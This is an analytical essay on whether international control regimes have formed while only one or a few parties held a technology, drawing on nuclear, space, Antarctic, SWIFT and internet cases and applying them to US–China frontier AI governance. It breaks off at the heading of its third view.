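# Have international control regimes formed while very few parties held the technology?

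## What the question asks and how it can be tested

International control of a technology means an agreement among states on who may have it or what anyone may do with it. States have reached such agreements on nuclear weapons, Antarctica and outer space, and have failed to reach many others. One explanation is that negotiated control requires several parties to have the technology already when talks begin. On this view, a state that alone has a weapon loses something by accepting limits and gets nothing back, because nobody else has anything to limit. Once its rivals have the weapon too, each state can accept limits in exchange for limits on the others. Other scholars think that a few strong parties agree more easily than many do, or that strong parties readily write control agreements whose terms bind everyone but themselves.

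Which view is right matters for AI because a handful of companies in two countries build the strongest systems. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes one race among about five companies and another between the United States and China, and finds little sign of an arms control agreement between the two governments. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and suggests that the size of this gap may strongly affect what each government would want from a treaty. If control has to wait for parity, meaning roughly equal capability among rivals, a government that wants a treaty can expect little until the gap closes. If small groups agree more easily, talks are best held now, because each new entrant makes agreement harder.

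The claim that control regimes form only after one party loses its monopoly on a technology has several versions. The loosest requires only that a second party hold the technology. A stricter one requires parity, or mutual vulnerability, where each side could still destroy the other after being struck first. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), Boudreaux and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, take the stricter view, arguing that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

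In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) focuses on what the parties expect. Daley imagines a deal in which the United States and China declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of computation. Both might sign if neither expects a small lead to turn into a lasting monopoly. If the leader does expect that, it has no reason to join, since a warning system would only help the country that is behind. These versions of the question can give different answers for the same case. In 1957 three states had the bomb, which met the loose condition, but the American arsenal was far larger than the other two, so the strict condition was not met.

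### What counts as a regime

Political scientists call a lasting arrangement of this kind a regime. *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) gives the usual definition, a set of "principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures around which actors' expectations converge" in some area of relations between states. These may be written or merely understood. *The Demand for International Regimes* (Keohane, 1982) quotes the same definition.

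The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has all four parts. Its members share a principle, which Krasner defines as a belief about facts or about right and wrong. They believe that war becomes more likely as more states get the bomb. Its norms, meaning rights and obligations, include the duty of states without the bomb to stay without it. Its rules are more specific, such as the requirement that non-nuclear members accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check whether civilian nuclear material is going into weapons. Its procedure for making decisions together includes a review conference every five years.

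Krasner adds two tests that help sort cases. The first separates regimes from temporary bargains. Following the political scientist Robert Jervis, Krasner argues that the restraints armies observed in the Korean War, such as leaving the enemy's sanctuaries unbombed, were not a regime, because each side kept to them only while it benefited. The second test separates changes within a regime from the creation of a new one. A regime stays in place when its rules change under the same principles and norms, but new norms make a new regime. By that standard, the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 and the treaty of 1968 are separate events. The agency's founding statute applied safeguards mainly to projects that went through the agency and did not oblige any state to do without the bomb, whereas the treaty obliged some states to do so.

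Regimes also differ in the problem they solve. A control regime, such as the 1968 treaty, limits who may have a technology or what they may do with it. A coordination regime lets many parties use one system together. One example is the internet's root, the master list at the top of the naming system, which computers consult to find addresses ending in .com or .uk.

The difference shows up in who gains by cheating. Suppose that two states can each build a weapon or abstain. Each state's best outcome is to build while the other abstains (scored 4), followed by both abstaining (3), both building (2), and abstaining alone (1). Whatever the other does, a state scores one point more by building, 4 instead of 3 or 2 instead of 1. So both build and score 2, though both would have preferred 3. This is the prisoners' dilemma. An agreement to abstain can raise both to 3, but each still gains by breaking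 it in secret, so each wants verification, a way to check on the other.

Stein (1982), in *Coordination and Collaboration*, describes coordination as self-enforcing, in the narrow sense that a party who leaves immediately harms itself, without anyone having to punish it. For example, nobody gains by secretly using a private list of internet names. Agreements that address a prisoners' dilemma, which Stein calls collaboration, need monitoring and some way to secure compliance.

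This limits what we can learn from the internet and the bank-messaging network SWIFT. If one party sets up a naming system and everyone else joins, that is no evidence that a sole holder of a weapon would accept limits on it. The two networks help answer the narrower question of whether a party that runs something everybody needs will share authority over it. That question still involves control, since whoever runs a network may be able to cut others off.

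Keohane uses "control-oriented" more broadly, for any regime through which members maintain some control over one another's behaviour, including through trade and currency rules. The narrower sense suits this question better because the question is about how many parties held a technology, and trade is not something a state can possess as it can a bomb.

### What a few parties can hold

A holder is a state, company or other body that can itself build or operate the technology at the time. A potential holder cannot yet do so but could within some years if it chose to. There are often many more potential holders than holders. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, notes that dozens of states could make or acquire nuclear weapons but only ten ever have. A near-monopoly exists when there are one to about five holders and nobody else can match them soon.

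A few parties may hold the technology itself, as the United States held the bomb in 1946, or they may control the supply of an input. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, and in the mid-1970s the main exporters of nuclear material and equipment formed a suppliers' group to restrict who could buy. Canada, West Germany and Japan belonged to the group although they had no nuclear weapons, and their leverage came from what they sold. AI is similar in that firms that have never trained a leading model make the chips and the chip-making machines.

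A party may instead hold the operation of a shared system, for which the know-how is often ordinary. Any competent engineer can set up a rival root for the internet, but almost nobody would use it, because everyone else is on the existing one. This kind of monopoly rests on the number of users, so the threat to it is that they leave together. A competitor's laboratory does not threaten it as the Soviet bomb programme threatened the American monopoly. The potential holders to count are therefore groups large enough to run a network of their own.

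### Four questions, seven cases

Fair comparison means putting the same questions to every case. Four cover the claim and its rivals.

1. How many holders were there on the day of agreement? Where talks failed, the date of the proposal has to stand in.
2. How many potential holders were there, and how soon did the holders expect them? What holders believed counts as much as what turned out to be true. Vermeer notes that some American officials expected to keep their monopoly indefinitely, or at least for the foreseeable future, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.
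3. Whom did the agreement bind: the holders, the others, or both? Keohane draws this line too, between regimes that order their members' own conduct and regimes that aim at outsiders, and gives the nuclear suppliers' club as a case where outsiders were an explicit target. Self-binding, a holder's acceptance of rules on its own use, is what the claim is really about.
4. What did the holders give up? A promise to forgo something that nobody wanted is cheap, and by Krasner's first test it may hardly amount to a regime, since the holder is only doing what it would have done anyway.

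The first of these has a short answer in each case.

| Case | Date | Holders |
|---|---|---|
| American proposal for international control of atomic energy | 1946 | 1 state |
| Founding of the IAEA | 1957 | 3 states |
| Antarctic Treaty | 1959 | 12 states |
| Outer Space Treaty | January 1967 | 3 states |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | 5 states |
| Founding of SWIFT | 1973 | 239 banks |
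| New arrangements for the internet's root | 1998 | 1 government |

Some of these counts are firmer than others. Only the United States had the bomb in 1946. The Soviet Union and Britain had it by 1957, and France and China by 1968. The count of five covers states that had openly tested a weapon, which is also the criterion the treaty used. Israel has never openly tested one but had probably assembled its first devices by 1968, which would make six. For space, the count covers states that had launched a satellite on their own rocket, which the Soviet Union had done in 1957, the United States in 1958 and France in 1965. Britain, Canada and Italy also had satellites in orbit, but had launched them on American rockets. In 1998 the American government had final authority over changes to the root zone of the internet's domain name system.

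The figures for Antarctica and SWIFT use a looser meaning of "holder". According to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023), the twelve signatories were the states that had sent scientists to work in the region for the International Geophysical Year, a joint research programme of 1957–58. They "held" the continent only in the sense that they could work there, though seven of them also claimed parts of it. Belspo, the Belgian government's science policy office, lists all twelve. Swift's *Our story* gives 239 banks from 15 countries in 1973, but the network went live only in 1977, so the founders were its future users and owners. When states signed the convention that covers deep-seabed mining, in 1982, nobody was mining the deep seabed commercially, so the number of holders was arguably zero.

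Having few holders is not enough to make a near-monopoly. Five states had the bomb in 1968, which fits the numerical part of the definition, but Vermeer recalls President Kennedy's prediction that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have it by the 1970s. If Kennedy was even half right about who could build one, many other states could have matched the holders before long. In 1946 the United States was the only country with the bomb, and its monopoly lasted three more years.

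The strict form of the claim is that no regime binds a holder while it is the only one with the technology. Only a case with a single holder can refute this, and there are two: the bomb in 1946 and the internet's root in 1998. The second is mostly a coordination regime, so the bomb is the only direct test. The cases with three, five or twelve holders are consistent with the claim but cannot show that a regime would have been impossible earlier. They are more useful for testing stricter versions of the claim, because they let us check whether the holders were near parity when they signed.

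### What so few cases can show

The seven cases are a small sample, and they are not independent. Three concern nuclear weapons, and the agreements of 1957 and 1968 both grew out of the failure of 1946. The United States took part in all seven, and in both cases where only one country had the technology, that country was the United States. A pattern across the cases might reflect American policy or the Cold War as easily as any general effect of monopoly.

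These cases are also famous, and choosing cases for their fame is a poor way to draw a sample. Vermeer openly acknowledges studying nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering mainly because influential people already propose them as models for AI. Hatz found 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case alone. Failures get less attention, though CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, for example, examined failed attempts at arms control alongside successful ones. The ban on permanently blinding lasers has worked well so far, while attempts to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities brought no lasting restraint.

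Even a complete list of successful regimes could mislead. For about four of the 81 years since the first nuclear test, only one country had the bomb, so an agreement signed on a random date would have had roughly a one in twenty chance of falling in that period. Agreements also take time to negotiate. The fact that nearly all nuclear agreements came later is therefore only weak evidence that they could not have been reached during the monopoly.

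There is also a bias in the other direction. If a sole holder made clear it would not bargain, other governments may never have drafted a proposal, leaving historians no conference or treaty text to study. Such cases would support the claim, but they are the hardest to find. The American proposal of 1946 is unusual because it failed yet left extensive records. The same lack of records hides any sole holder that quietly limited itself without an agreement, which would count against the claim.

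The cases cannot yield a rate, such as how often monopolists agree to limits. But one clear counterexample is enough to disprove a claim that they never do, and the cases can also show why particular governments acted. If a holder began to bargain only after a rival's test, and its officials gave the test as their reason, that is better evidence than the number of holders at the time of signing. If officials offered terms while they still thought they were years ahead, that counts strongly against the claim, even if the talks later failed.

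## The first view: agreement has to wait for a second holder

On this view, a sole holder that accepts limits gives up an advantage and gets nothing comparable in return. The other states also have reason to refuse, because an agreement made at that stage would probably keep them behind. Most agreements also need some form of checking, which can mean letting foreigners into laboratories and bases, and this is riskier for a weak state than for a strong one. All of these difficulties shrink when a rival gets the technology too. The rival has something to trade, an agreement no longer preserves one state's lead, and a state that can hit back has less to fear from inspectors who learn where it is vulnerable.

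### What a sole holder gives up

An example in invented units helps show what the argument depends on. Suppose a state looks 20 years ahead. It gains 10 units a year while it is the sole holder. After T years a rival catches up, and the state then loses 4 units a year in an arms race until the 20 years are over. If it signed an agreement today, it would instead gain 2 units a year.

Signing brings 2 × 20 = 40 units. Refusing brings 10T during the monopoly minus 4(20 − T) during the race, or 14T − 80. The state should sign if 40 is more than 14T − 80, which means T is below about 8.6 years. A state that expects four years alone would get −24 by refusing, so it signs, while one that expects ten years would get 60, so it refuses. There is only one holder in both cases, and the choice depends on how long the state expects its lead to last.

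The choice depends on the average expected lead, so a modest chance of a very long lead can outweigh a probable short one. Suppose officials think the rival has a 70 per cent chance of catching up in four years and a 30 per cent chance of not catching up within the 20 years. Their expected lead is 8.8 years, which makes refusing worth 43.2, so they refuse even though they think the rival will probably catch up soon. Impatience also favours refusing, because the good years of a monopoly come before the bad ones.

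All this assumes that refusing now leads to a race. If the same agreement is still on offer when the rival arrives, the state can keep its monopoly until then and sign. That brings 10T + 2(20 − T) = 8T + 40, which is always more than 40.

| Years alone (T) | Refuse, then race | Refuse, then sign when the rival arrives | Sign now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −24 | 72 | 40 |
| 8 | 32 | 104 | 40 |
| 9 | 46 | 112 | 40 |
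| 20 | 200 | 200 | 40 |

The claim that agreement has to wait is most convincing in the third column. Even a state that expects to be the only holder for just four years should wait if it puts the chance of a later deal above two-thirds. Signing early makes sense only if the state believes both that its lead will be short and that its rival may not want to negotiate after catching up.

The whole calculation is open to an objection from the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019). In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, they doubt that a belief in superiority can by itself prevent a deal, since a government that wants to stay superior should still want to do so as cheaply as possible. In the example, a sole holder could pay its rival 3 units a year to stay out and keep 7 for itself, or 140 over the 20 years, which is far more than 40. So a sole holder may well want an agreement that leaves its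 monopoly alone, though the rival might not take the payment.

### Why the party behind refuses

Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND think a rival generally would not accept a proposal that locks in another nation's advantage. Hatz reports that they believe the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They expect rivals to see such a proposal for AI as unfair too.

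Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, apply this to "pacing", the deliberate slowing of frontier AI development. They wrote in October 2026, soon after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for a slowdown. They think China will not agree to a deal that puts it permanently in second place, so they conclude that the American government must be ready to threaten to hold China back ("throttling") and to give up throttling in exchange for a mutual slowdown. Such a threat makes refusing worse for China, but it does not make second place more attractive, and a government that signed under pressure would have a motive to leave once the pressure eased.

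Some Chinese officials and advisers may also see the nuclear precedent as a warning. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that the two superpowers slowly built up nuclear coordination after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". This is a single remark by an unnamed person, but it fits what Goldstein and Salib expect.

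Some American hawks describe China's position differently. The National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank, published an argument that China strongly prefers arms control on AI, partly because it intends to cheat and partly because it is behind (NIPP, 2026). If that is right, the party that is behind may be the one asking for a treaty.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile once the terms are specified. A freeze at present levels keeps the laggard behind, while an equal ceiling somewhere above present levels lets it catch up as the leader stands still. A post by alesziegler on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, makes this distinction and suggests that China might accept the same ceiling as the United States but not a lower one. The leader would lose its lead under an equal ceiling, so each side prefers the deal that the other dislikes. Perry World House's *Obstacles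 to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the general point that both sides gain from a deal, but each holds out for better terms. This particular dispute disappears if the two sides are already equal, because a freeze and an equal ceiling are then the same.

Side payments might also remove it. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that the American government could offer China tightly controlled access to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, in exchange for restraint.

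### What inspectors see

Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals seldom agree to limit their arms. Arming is expensive, so two rivals could nearly always save money by agreeing on the balance of forces they would have reached anyway. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state can prove that it is keeping its word by letting the other side inspect. The difficulty is that inspectors may also learn things the state wants to keep secret.

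In their formal model, one state may arm and another watches it. A deal has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that the watching state has a good enough chance of catching a secret build-up. The security requirement is that what it learns does not help it so much in a war or an arms race that it would rather use the knowledge than keep the deal.

With discounting left out, the transparency requirement looks like this:

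(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watcher catches one that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides save by having a deal, G is what the cheater gains by becoming armed, and k is the cost of trying. The right side is the temptation to cheat, and the left side is the reward that the cheater can expect to lose. If S = 10, G = 80 and k = 1, which are again invented values, the watcher must be able to catch a secret programme about 26 per cent of the time when its chance of success is 5 per cent per period, and 67 per cent of the time when that chance is 10 per cent. Faster programmes need closer inspection, which gives away more secrets, and at some point no level of inspection can both deter cheating and protect the secrets.

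Coe and Vaynman test this on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, and the powers never agreed on them. Britain objected to inspections because its stocks of war material had run down, and the First Lord of the Admiralty feared that inspectors would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard". That would have given France reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

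Iraq in the 1990s is their most striking example of a weak state with something to lose. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of his palaces and the security office that protected him. The United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

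Strong states worry about inspection too. A 1951 CIA report warned that thorough inspection would raise the risk of disclosing sensitive American information. In the 1980s American officials proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile sites, then decided that they could not accept such inspections themselves. It is therefore only partly true that inspection exposes the weaker side more, since a weak state fears that inspectors will find its weaknesses and a leading state fears for its technology. With frontier AI, the leader might have the most to hide, because inspectors could learn how to build the systems.

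One of Coe and Vaynman's observations does give the first view a mechanism. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs make less difference when there are many already. So fairly crude monitoring may be enough when both sides have large arsenals. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the 1972 limits on American and Soviet missiles, but large arsenals would have made satellite monitoring easier.

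The treaty that abolished the two superpowers' land-based intermediate-range missiles is harder to explain on the first view. Both sides had enormous arsenals throughout the talks, which failed between 1980 and 1983 and succeeded in 1987, so a second holder was not enough to produce agreement. In between, the negotiators had worked out a milder form of inspection, including a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing how the permitted ones worked. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their military resisted inspection mostly to hide waste and incompetence. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that political upheaval inside a state, such as a change of leader, can also make arms control possible, according to the summary by New Books Network.

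### When the strong can manage alone

Outside the weapons field, Krasner compared several areas of global communications in 1991. He found no regime for radio broadcasting across borders or for remote sensing (observing other countries from satellites). In both areas power was lopsided and the stronger states did as they pleased. Governments also disagreed about basic principles, such as whether one country may broadcast into another without its consent.

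Regimes did form for the radio spectrum and for telecommunications. Two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other no matter which country is stronger, and an international telephone call needs a working network at the other end. No state could solve these problems alone, and power was also more evenly spread among states.

Krasner's comparison supports the first view, since regimes were missing where one side was far ahead, but it does not isolate the cause. The areas without a regime had both lopsided power and disputed principles, and the areas with one also posed coordination problems, where even the strongest state loses if there are no common rules. The comparison suggests that a better test than the number of holders is whether the strongest party can get what it wants without the others. A state with the only atomic bomb mostly can, but a state with the only telephone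 network cannot call abroad. The arrival of a second holder is one way a strong state can lose that ability, and there may be others.

Krasner also found that relative power largely decided the terms. Many possible agreements would leave everybody better off than no agreement, but they divide the gains differently, and the stronger states tended to get the division they preferred. When new technologies shifted power, states disputed the old rules. A country that expects to catch up can conclude from this that it should wait for better terms.

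### What parity would have to mean for AI

Boudreaux and colleagues think that control needs mutual vulnerability and not just a second holder. In Hatz's account, they doubt that a broad AI agreement is likely until the major powers share some idea of "AI stability" and see a benefit in collective restraint. That condition is hard to meet because two states with equally good AI models may each still hope to pull ahead, whereas two states with large nuclear arsenals can see that neither would survive a war.

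*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) states the condition more exactly. Mutual restraint lasts only while each country has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. An agreement between equals therefore breaks down if a short secret lead is enough to win. By this reasoning, parity could even be a bad time for a deal if AI research moves so fast that a few months of secret work decide the outcome.

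The record so far is mixed. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a model that matched the performance of OpenAI's o1. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that collaboration was now the rational American response, which is what the first view would recommend once a second holder appears. Many Americans instead called on the government to make sure that the United States won the race, and in 2026 Ferguson still found little sign of an arms control agreement.

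### A rival who has not yet arrived

One reply to the first view is that a holder can fear a rival before the rival exists. In the worked example, a state signs while it is still the only holder if it expects a second one soon and doubts that it can get a deal later. Fear of the race itself has a similar effect. If the race in the example does 10 units of harm a year instead of 4, the state should sign when it expects to be the only holder for less than 12 years, up from 8.6. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China and the United States both have a vital interest in averting a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further and call mutual restraint the rational choice for each state.

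Fear can also make a holder speed up. The example treats the length of the lead as fixed, but a real government can spend to extend it. A state that expects eight years alone should sign, since refusing is worth 32. If 20 units of extra spending would buy three more years, refusing becomes worth 54 and the state should race. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, objects to this kind of reasoning about China, arguing that people who warn that China will win if American companies slow down have misread what China can do. The title refers to the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles.

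Estimates of the lead differ depending on what they measure. Finke's figure of about seven months compares models. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is about nine times as much computing power for AI, and that the United States could therefore slow down without losing much. If so, a leader can restrain itself and stay ahead, which weakens the claim that a dominant holder loses by accepting limits. But Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse a deal that keeps the United States comfortably ahead, so Parrack's argument supports restraint by one country better than it supports a treaty.

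A rival can also have another kind of leverage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes an invented scenario in which an American company alone has an AI system that can do almost all remote work, and the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. China threatens war if development continues. Although no second party has acquired the technology, the two governments agree that China may verify that American development is moving slowly, and nearly all the monitoring takes place in the United States. China can make the threat because it already has nuclear weapons, which no rival of the United States had in 1946.

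## The second view: fewer holders make agreement easier

The second view is that agreement is easier when fewer governments have to consent. The philosopher David Hume observed around 1740 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own together, because each can see that the project will fail if he does nothing. A thousand owners could hardly manage it, since each would look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes the passage as an early account of free-riding, or enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to it.

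### Why small groups can pay for what they share

The economist Mancur Olson turned this into a theory in a 1965 book about public goods, which are benefits that reach everyone in a group whether or not they helped to provide them, such as clean air. *Collective Action*, a dictionary entry (Olson 2008), gives the example of two large firms that would gain equally from a tax break. Each gets half the benefit of its own lobbying, which may be enough to make lobbying alone worthwhile. Each also notices what the other does, so they have a reason to bargain. With ten identical firms, each gets only a tenth of the benefit, and with a million, nobody notices if one stops lobbying.

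Suppose that every unit spent on monitoring a technology is worth 5 units to a group of states, shared equally. With two states, a state that spends one unit gets back 2.5, so it gains by spending regardless of what the other does. With ten states, it gets back 0.5 and loses by spending alone, even though all ten would be better off if they all spent.

Wikisum's *The logic of collective action*, a set of study notes on Olson's 1965 book, says he calls the easiest case a "privileged group". In such a group, a member gains more from the good than it would cost to provide alone, so that member will pay for all of it if necessary and the rest get it free. Olson calls this the "exploitation of the great by the small".

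A control regime may be closer to an all-or-nothing purchase. For example, a regime might cost 100, be useless unless fully paid for, and bring total gains of 105.

| How the states divide the gain of 105 | States that must agree to pay | Chance of success if each agrees nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 101, 2 and 2 | 1 | 90% |
| 40, 35 and 30 | 3 | 73% |
| 10.5 for each of ten states | 10 | 35% |

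In the first row, the largest state pays the whole 100 and is 1 better off. In the second row, no state would pay the 100 alone, but the three can contribute 38, 33 and 29 and each gain more than they pay. In the third row, each state pays 10 to gain 10.5. If one refuses, the other nine gain only 94.5 between them, less than the 100 required, so the regime fails.

One refusal would also end an agreement among three states, since the two largest gain only 75 together, less than the cost. The small group's agreement is therefore no more stable, but it is easier to reach because it needs three consents instead of ten. Larger gains would bring back free-riding. If every gain doubled, any two of the three states could cover the cost, and so could any five of the ten. Only one of the three could then hope to avoid paying, compared with half of the ten.

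Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) argue in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that violations are also easier to detect and attribute when only a few great powers hold a technology, because there are few suspects. Spies have fewer places to watch. Three states form three pairs that must trust each other, while ten form 45. But an inspector who knows exactly where to look may still learn too much, which is the difficulty Coe and Vaynman describe.

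Large groups can still act collectively through what Olson calls "selective incentives", which reward or punish members according to whether they have done their share. Some labour unions, for instance, made membership a condition of employment. States can similarly reserve a benefit for those who sign an agreement, as when the 1968 non-proliferation treaty offered help with civilian nuclear power to countries that promised not to build the bomb.

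### One leader or several

In the 1970s several scholars applied Olson's reasoning to the world economy, in what became known as hegemonic stability theory. Their two cases were Britain in the late nineteenth century and the United States in the mid-twentieth, when trade was unusually open and one state was unusually dominant. The economist Charles Kindleberger concluded in 1973 that a stable world economy needs "one stabilizer", a state with both the means and the interest to keep the system going. A similar argument about technology would make the sole holder the natural founder of a control regime, nearly the opposite of the first view.

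*The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal 1985) distinguishes a version of the theory in which the dominant state leads benevolently from one in which it coerces. Both assume that the other states cannot act together, which Snidal thought was probably false. If a few states gain enough between them, they can do what the dominant state did, and simple models showed that its decline could even leave the group better off, with a fairer division. Such a decline occurs between the first and second rows of the table, where the largest state's gain falls from 101 to 40, yet the regime survives and the burden no longer falls on one member.

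Later work mostly kept Snidal's conclusion but argued for it differently. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed that cooperation can outlast a dominant state but thought Snidal's defence of the point was ill-founded, and offered another model. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, called the original theory "rather thoroughly discredited" and modelled states that contribute repeatedly to a public good. In their model, a very large leader gathers a narrow coalition whose members contribute a lot and builds institutions for it, while a smaller leader gathers a broader coalition whose members contribute less.

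That trade-off is a problem for technology control, which tends to need both kinds of cooperation. The limits have to be strict, because a small breach may matter, and they have to cover everyone who could build the technology. A small group of great powers also does not automatically act as one. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* calls such a group a "group hegemon" and argues that it needs an institution to make its members work together.

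### The trade in nuclear equipment

The best test of this view on a dangerous technology is Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), a study of why so few states have built nuclear weapons. She identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, the two ways to make bomb material. Her data cover 1939 to 2014 and draw on twenty archives and sources in eight languages.

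Gheorghe divides the market into buyers, suppliers and "thwarters", her word for great powers that try to stop the bomb from spreading. Competition among suppliers helps the buyer. A government that sets four of ten possible suppliers against each other can choose from 210 combinations. In the 1950s, India let Western suppliers know just enough about its talks with their rivals, and Britain ended up providing a better reactor design than France had offered, on better terms. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test with a Canadian reactor and reprocessing technology of American origin.

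The great powers can stop the bidding by making suppliers follow the same rules, as a cartel does. A single dominant power can do this without negotiating with a rival. Two great powers can each discipline the suppliers in their own camp, if they are not too hostile to cooperate. With several great powers, any one of them may block a decision or leave enforcement to the others. Gheorghe therefore expects suppliers to be easiest to restrain when one power dominates and hardest when many powers compete intensely.

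| Period | Great powers | Rivalry between them | States that acquired the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–74 | 2 | intense | 7 |
| 1975–90 | 2 | mild | 2 |
| 1991–2014 | 1 | none | 1, while South Africa gave its weapons up |

The pattern fits this view, but it is stronger evidence about rivalry than about the number of great powers. The largest drop in new nuclear states, from seven to two, came while the number of great powers stayed the same. The evidence that moving from two great powers to one had an effect is the difference between two new nuclear states in 16 years and one in 24.

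Gheorghe's account of 1946 also complicates the count of holders. Only the United States had the bomb, but she counts two great powers and blames their rivalry for the failure of that year's attempt to put nuclear trade under a United Nations monopoly. The attempt failed even though two is the smallest number of parties that can negotiate.

Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, found Gheorghe's case persuasive but thought two other explanations would account for the trend more easily. The first is the growth of the non-proliferation rules themselves, from the 1968 treaty through nuclear-weapon-free zones to a 2004 Security Council resolution that obliged every country to control sensitive exports. The second is that suppliers learned from sharing too much at first. India's 1974 test shocked them, and they would probably never be so generous again, whoever dominated the world. The timing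 fits this second explanation well, since the United States and the Soviet Union began to organise the nuclear suppliers' group in 1975. The first explanation is harder to separate from Gheorghe's, because her theory is about when great powers can build such rules.

Early also pointed out that Gheorghe's most distinctive prediction, that the bomb will spread faster in a world of many great powers, had never been tested. A sharp rise in sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants over the next 10 to 20 years would support it. Her later book, *Market of Doom*, does not appear to test it either. The publisher's description gives three phases of the market with the same dates, ending in 2014. It adds the cases of China and Israel, which exploited the early competition, and of Brazil and Iraq, which came later and faced united suppliers. It also warns that a world of many great powers is returning.

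### An international monopoly on advanced AI

Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the small-numbers argument to a single holder. In their proposed "International Monopoly", governments would create one international body to control the most advanced AI. Many scholars and officials wanted this for atomic energy in the 1940s, and the three authors think governments should consider it again for AI.

Their main reason is that a monopoly needs less intrusive monitoring. If many states may develop AI up to some limit, inspectors have to look closely inside all of them. If one body is far ahead, inspectors only need to notice a newcomer before it catches up. Inspectors who need a year to find a secret project are fast enough if catching up takes three years, but too slow if it takes six months. The authors suggest that pooling resources in one body might produce a lead long enough to discourage others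 from trying, without the use of force. This approach may suit AI because training a leading model is very expensive while running one is cheap, and because one company, ASML, makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips.

They acknowledge that an international monopoly could erode national sovereignty, and that powerful states tend to fear a rival will cheat or capture the institution. The only precedent they list for such a monopoly is the American plan of 1946, which failed. They conclude that it is too soon to tell whether a monopoly, a non-proliferation regime or a treaty with inspections would be most feasible.

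Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe an effect that works against the second view. As a state or firm grows more confident of winning a race, it wants less regulation, or rules that keep others out, like the sole holder that expects a long lead. So when a field narrows because one competitor is pulling away, there are fewer parties to persuade, but the most important one becomes harder to persuade. Small numbers would help most when the few remaining competitors are still unsure which of them will win.

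### When the benefit is not shared

Olson's argument depends on a benefit that reaches the whole group. Snidal thought this assumption limited where hegemonic stability theory applies, because many things that states provide are not public goods. Open trade is an example, since members of a trade agreement can keep others out, and China spent years trying to join the World Trade Organization. Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, thought that critics of the theory had overstated their case. But she also thought the theory neglected the politics between states that have no government above them, where one state's gain can endanger another.

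The objection is stronger for weapons than for trade. Much of the value of having the only bomb, or a commercial lead in AI, comes from others not having it. In the example of the three states that gain 40, 35 and 30 from a regime that costs 100, if joining also ended a lead worth 25 to the first state, its gain would fall to 15. If the others gained nothing from the end of that lead, the total gain would be 80, and no way of sharing the cost would work, even among only three parties.

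If the others gain exactly what the leader loses, the total is still 105, but the leader will pay at most 15. The two states behind must pay at least 85 of the 100. A deal is still possible, but they would be paying most of the cost of a regime that brings the leader down to their level, and they might prefer to spend the money on catching up.

Holders do share an interest in having no more holders. Each is a little less secure when another state gets the bomb, and each benefits when any of the others prevents it. A regime that prevents this is close to the kind of good Olson had in mind, at least among the holders. The restraint Gheorghe measured was mostly of this kind, with great powers limiting what other countries could buy. A small group may therefore find it fairly easy to agree on rules for everyone else but still fail to agree on rules for itself.

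## The third view: such regimes bind everyone except the holder

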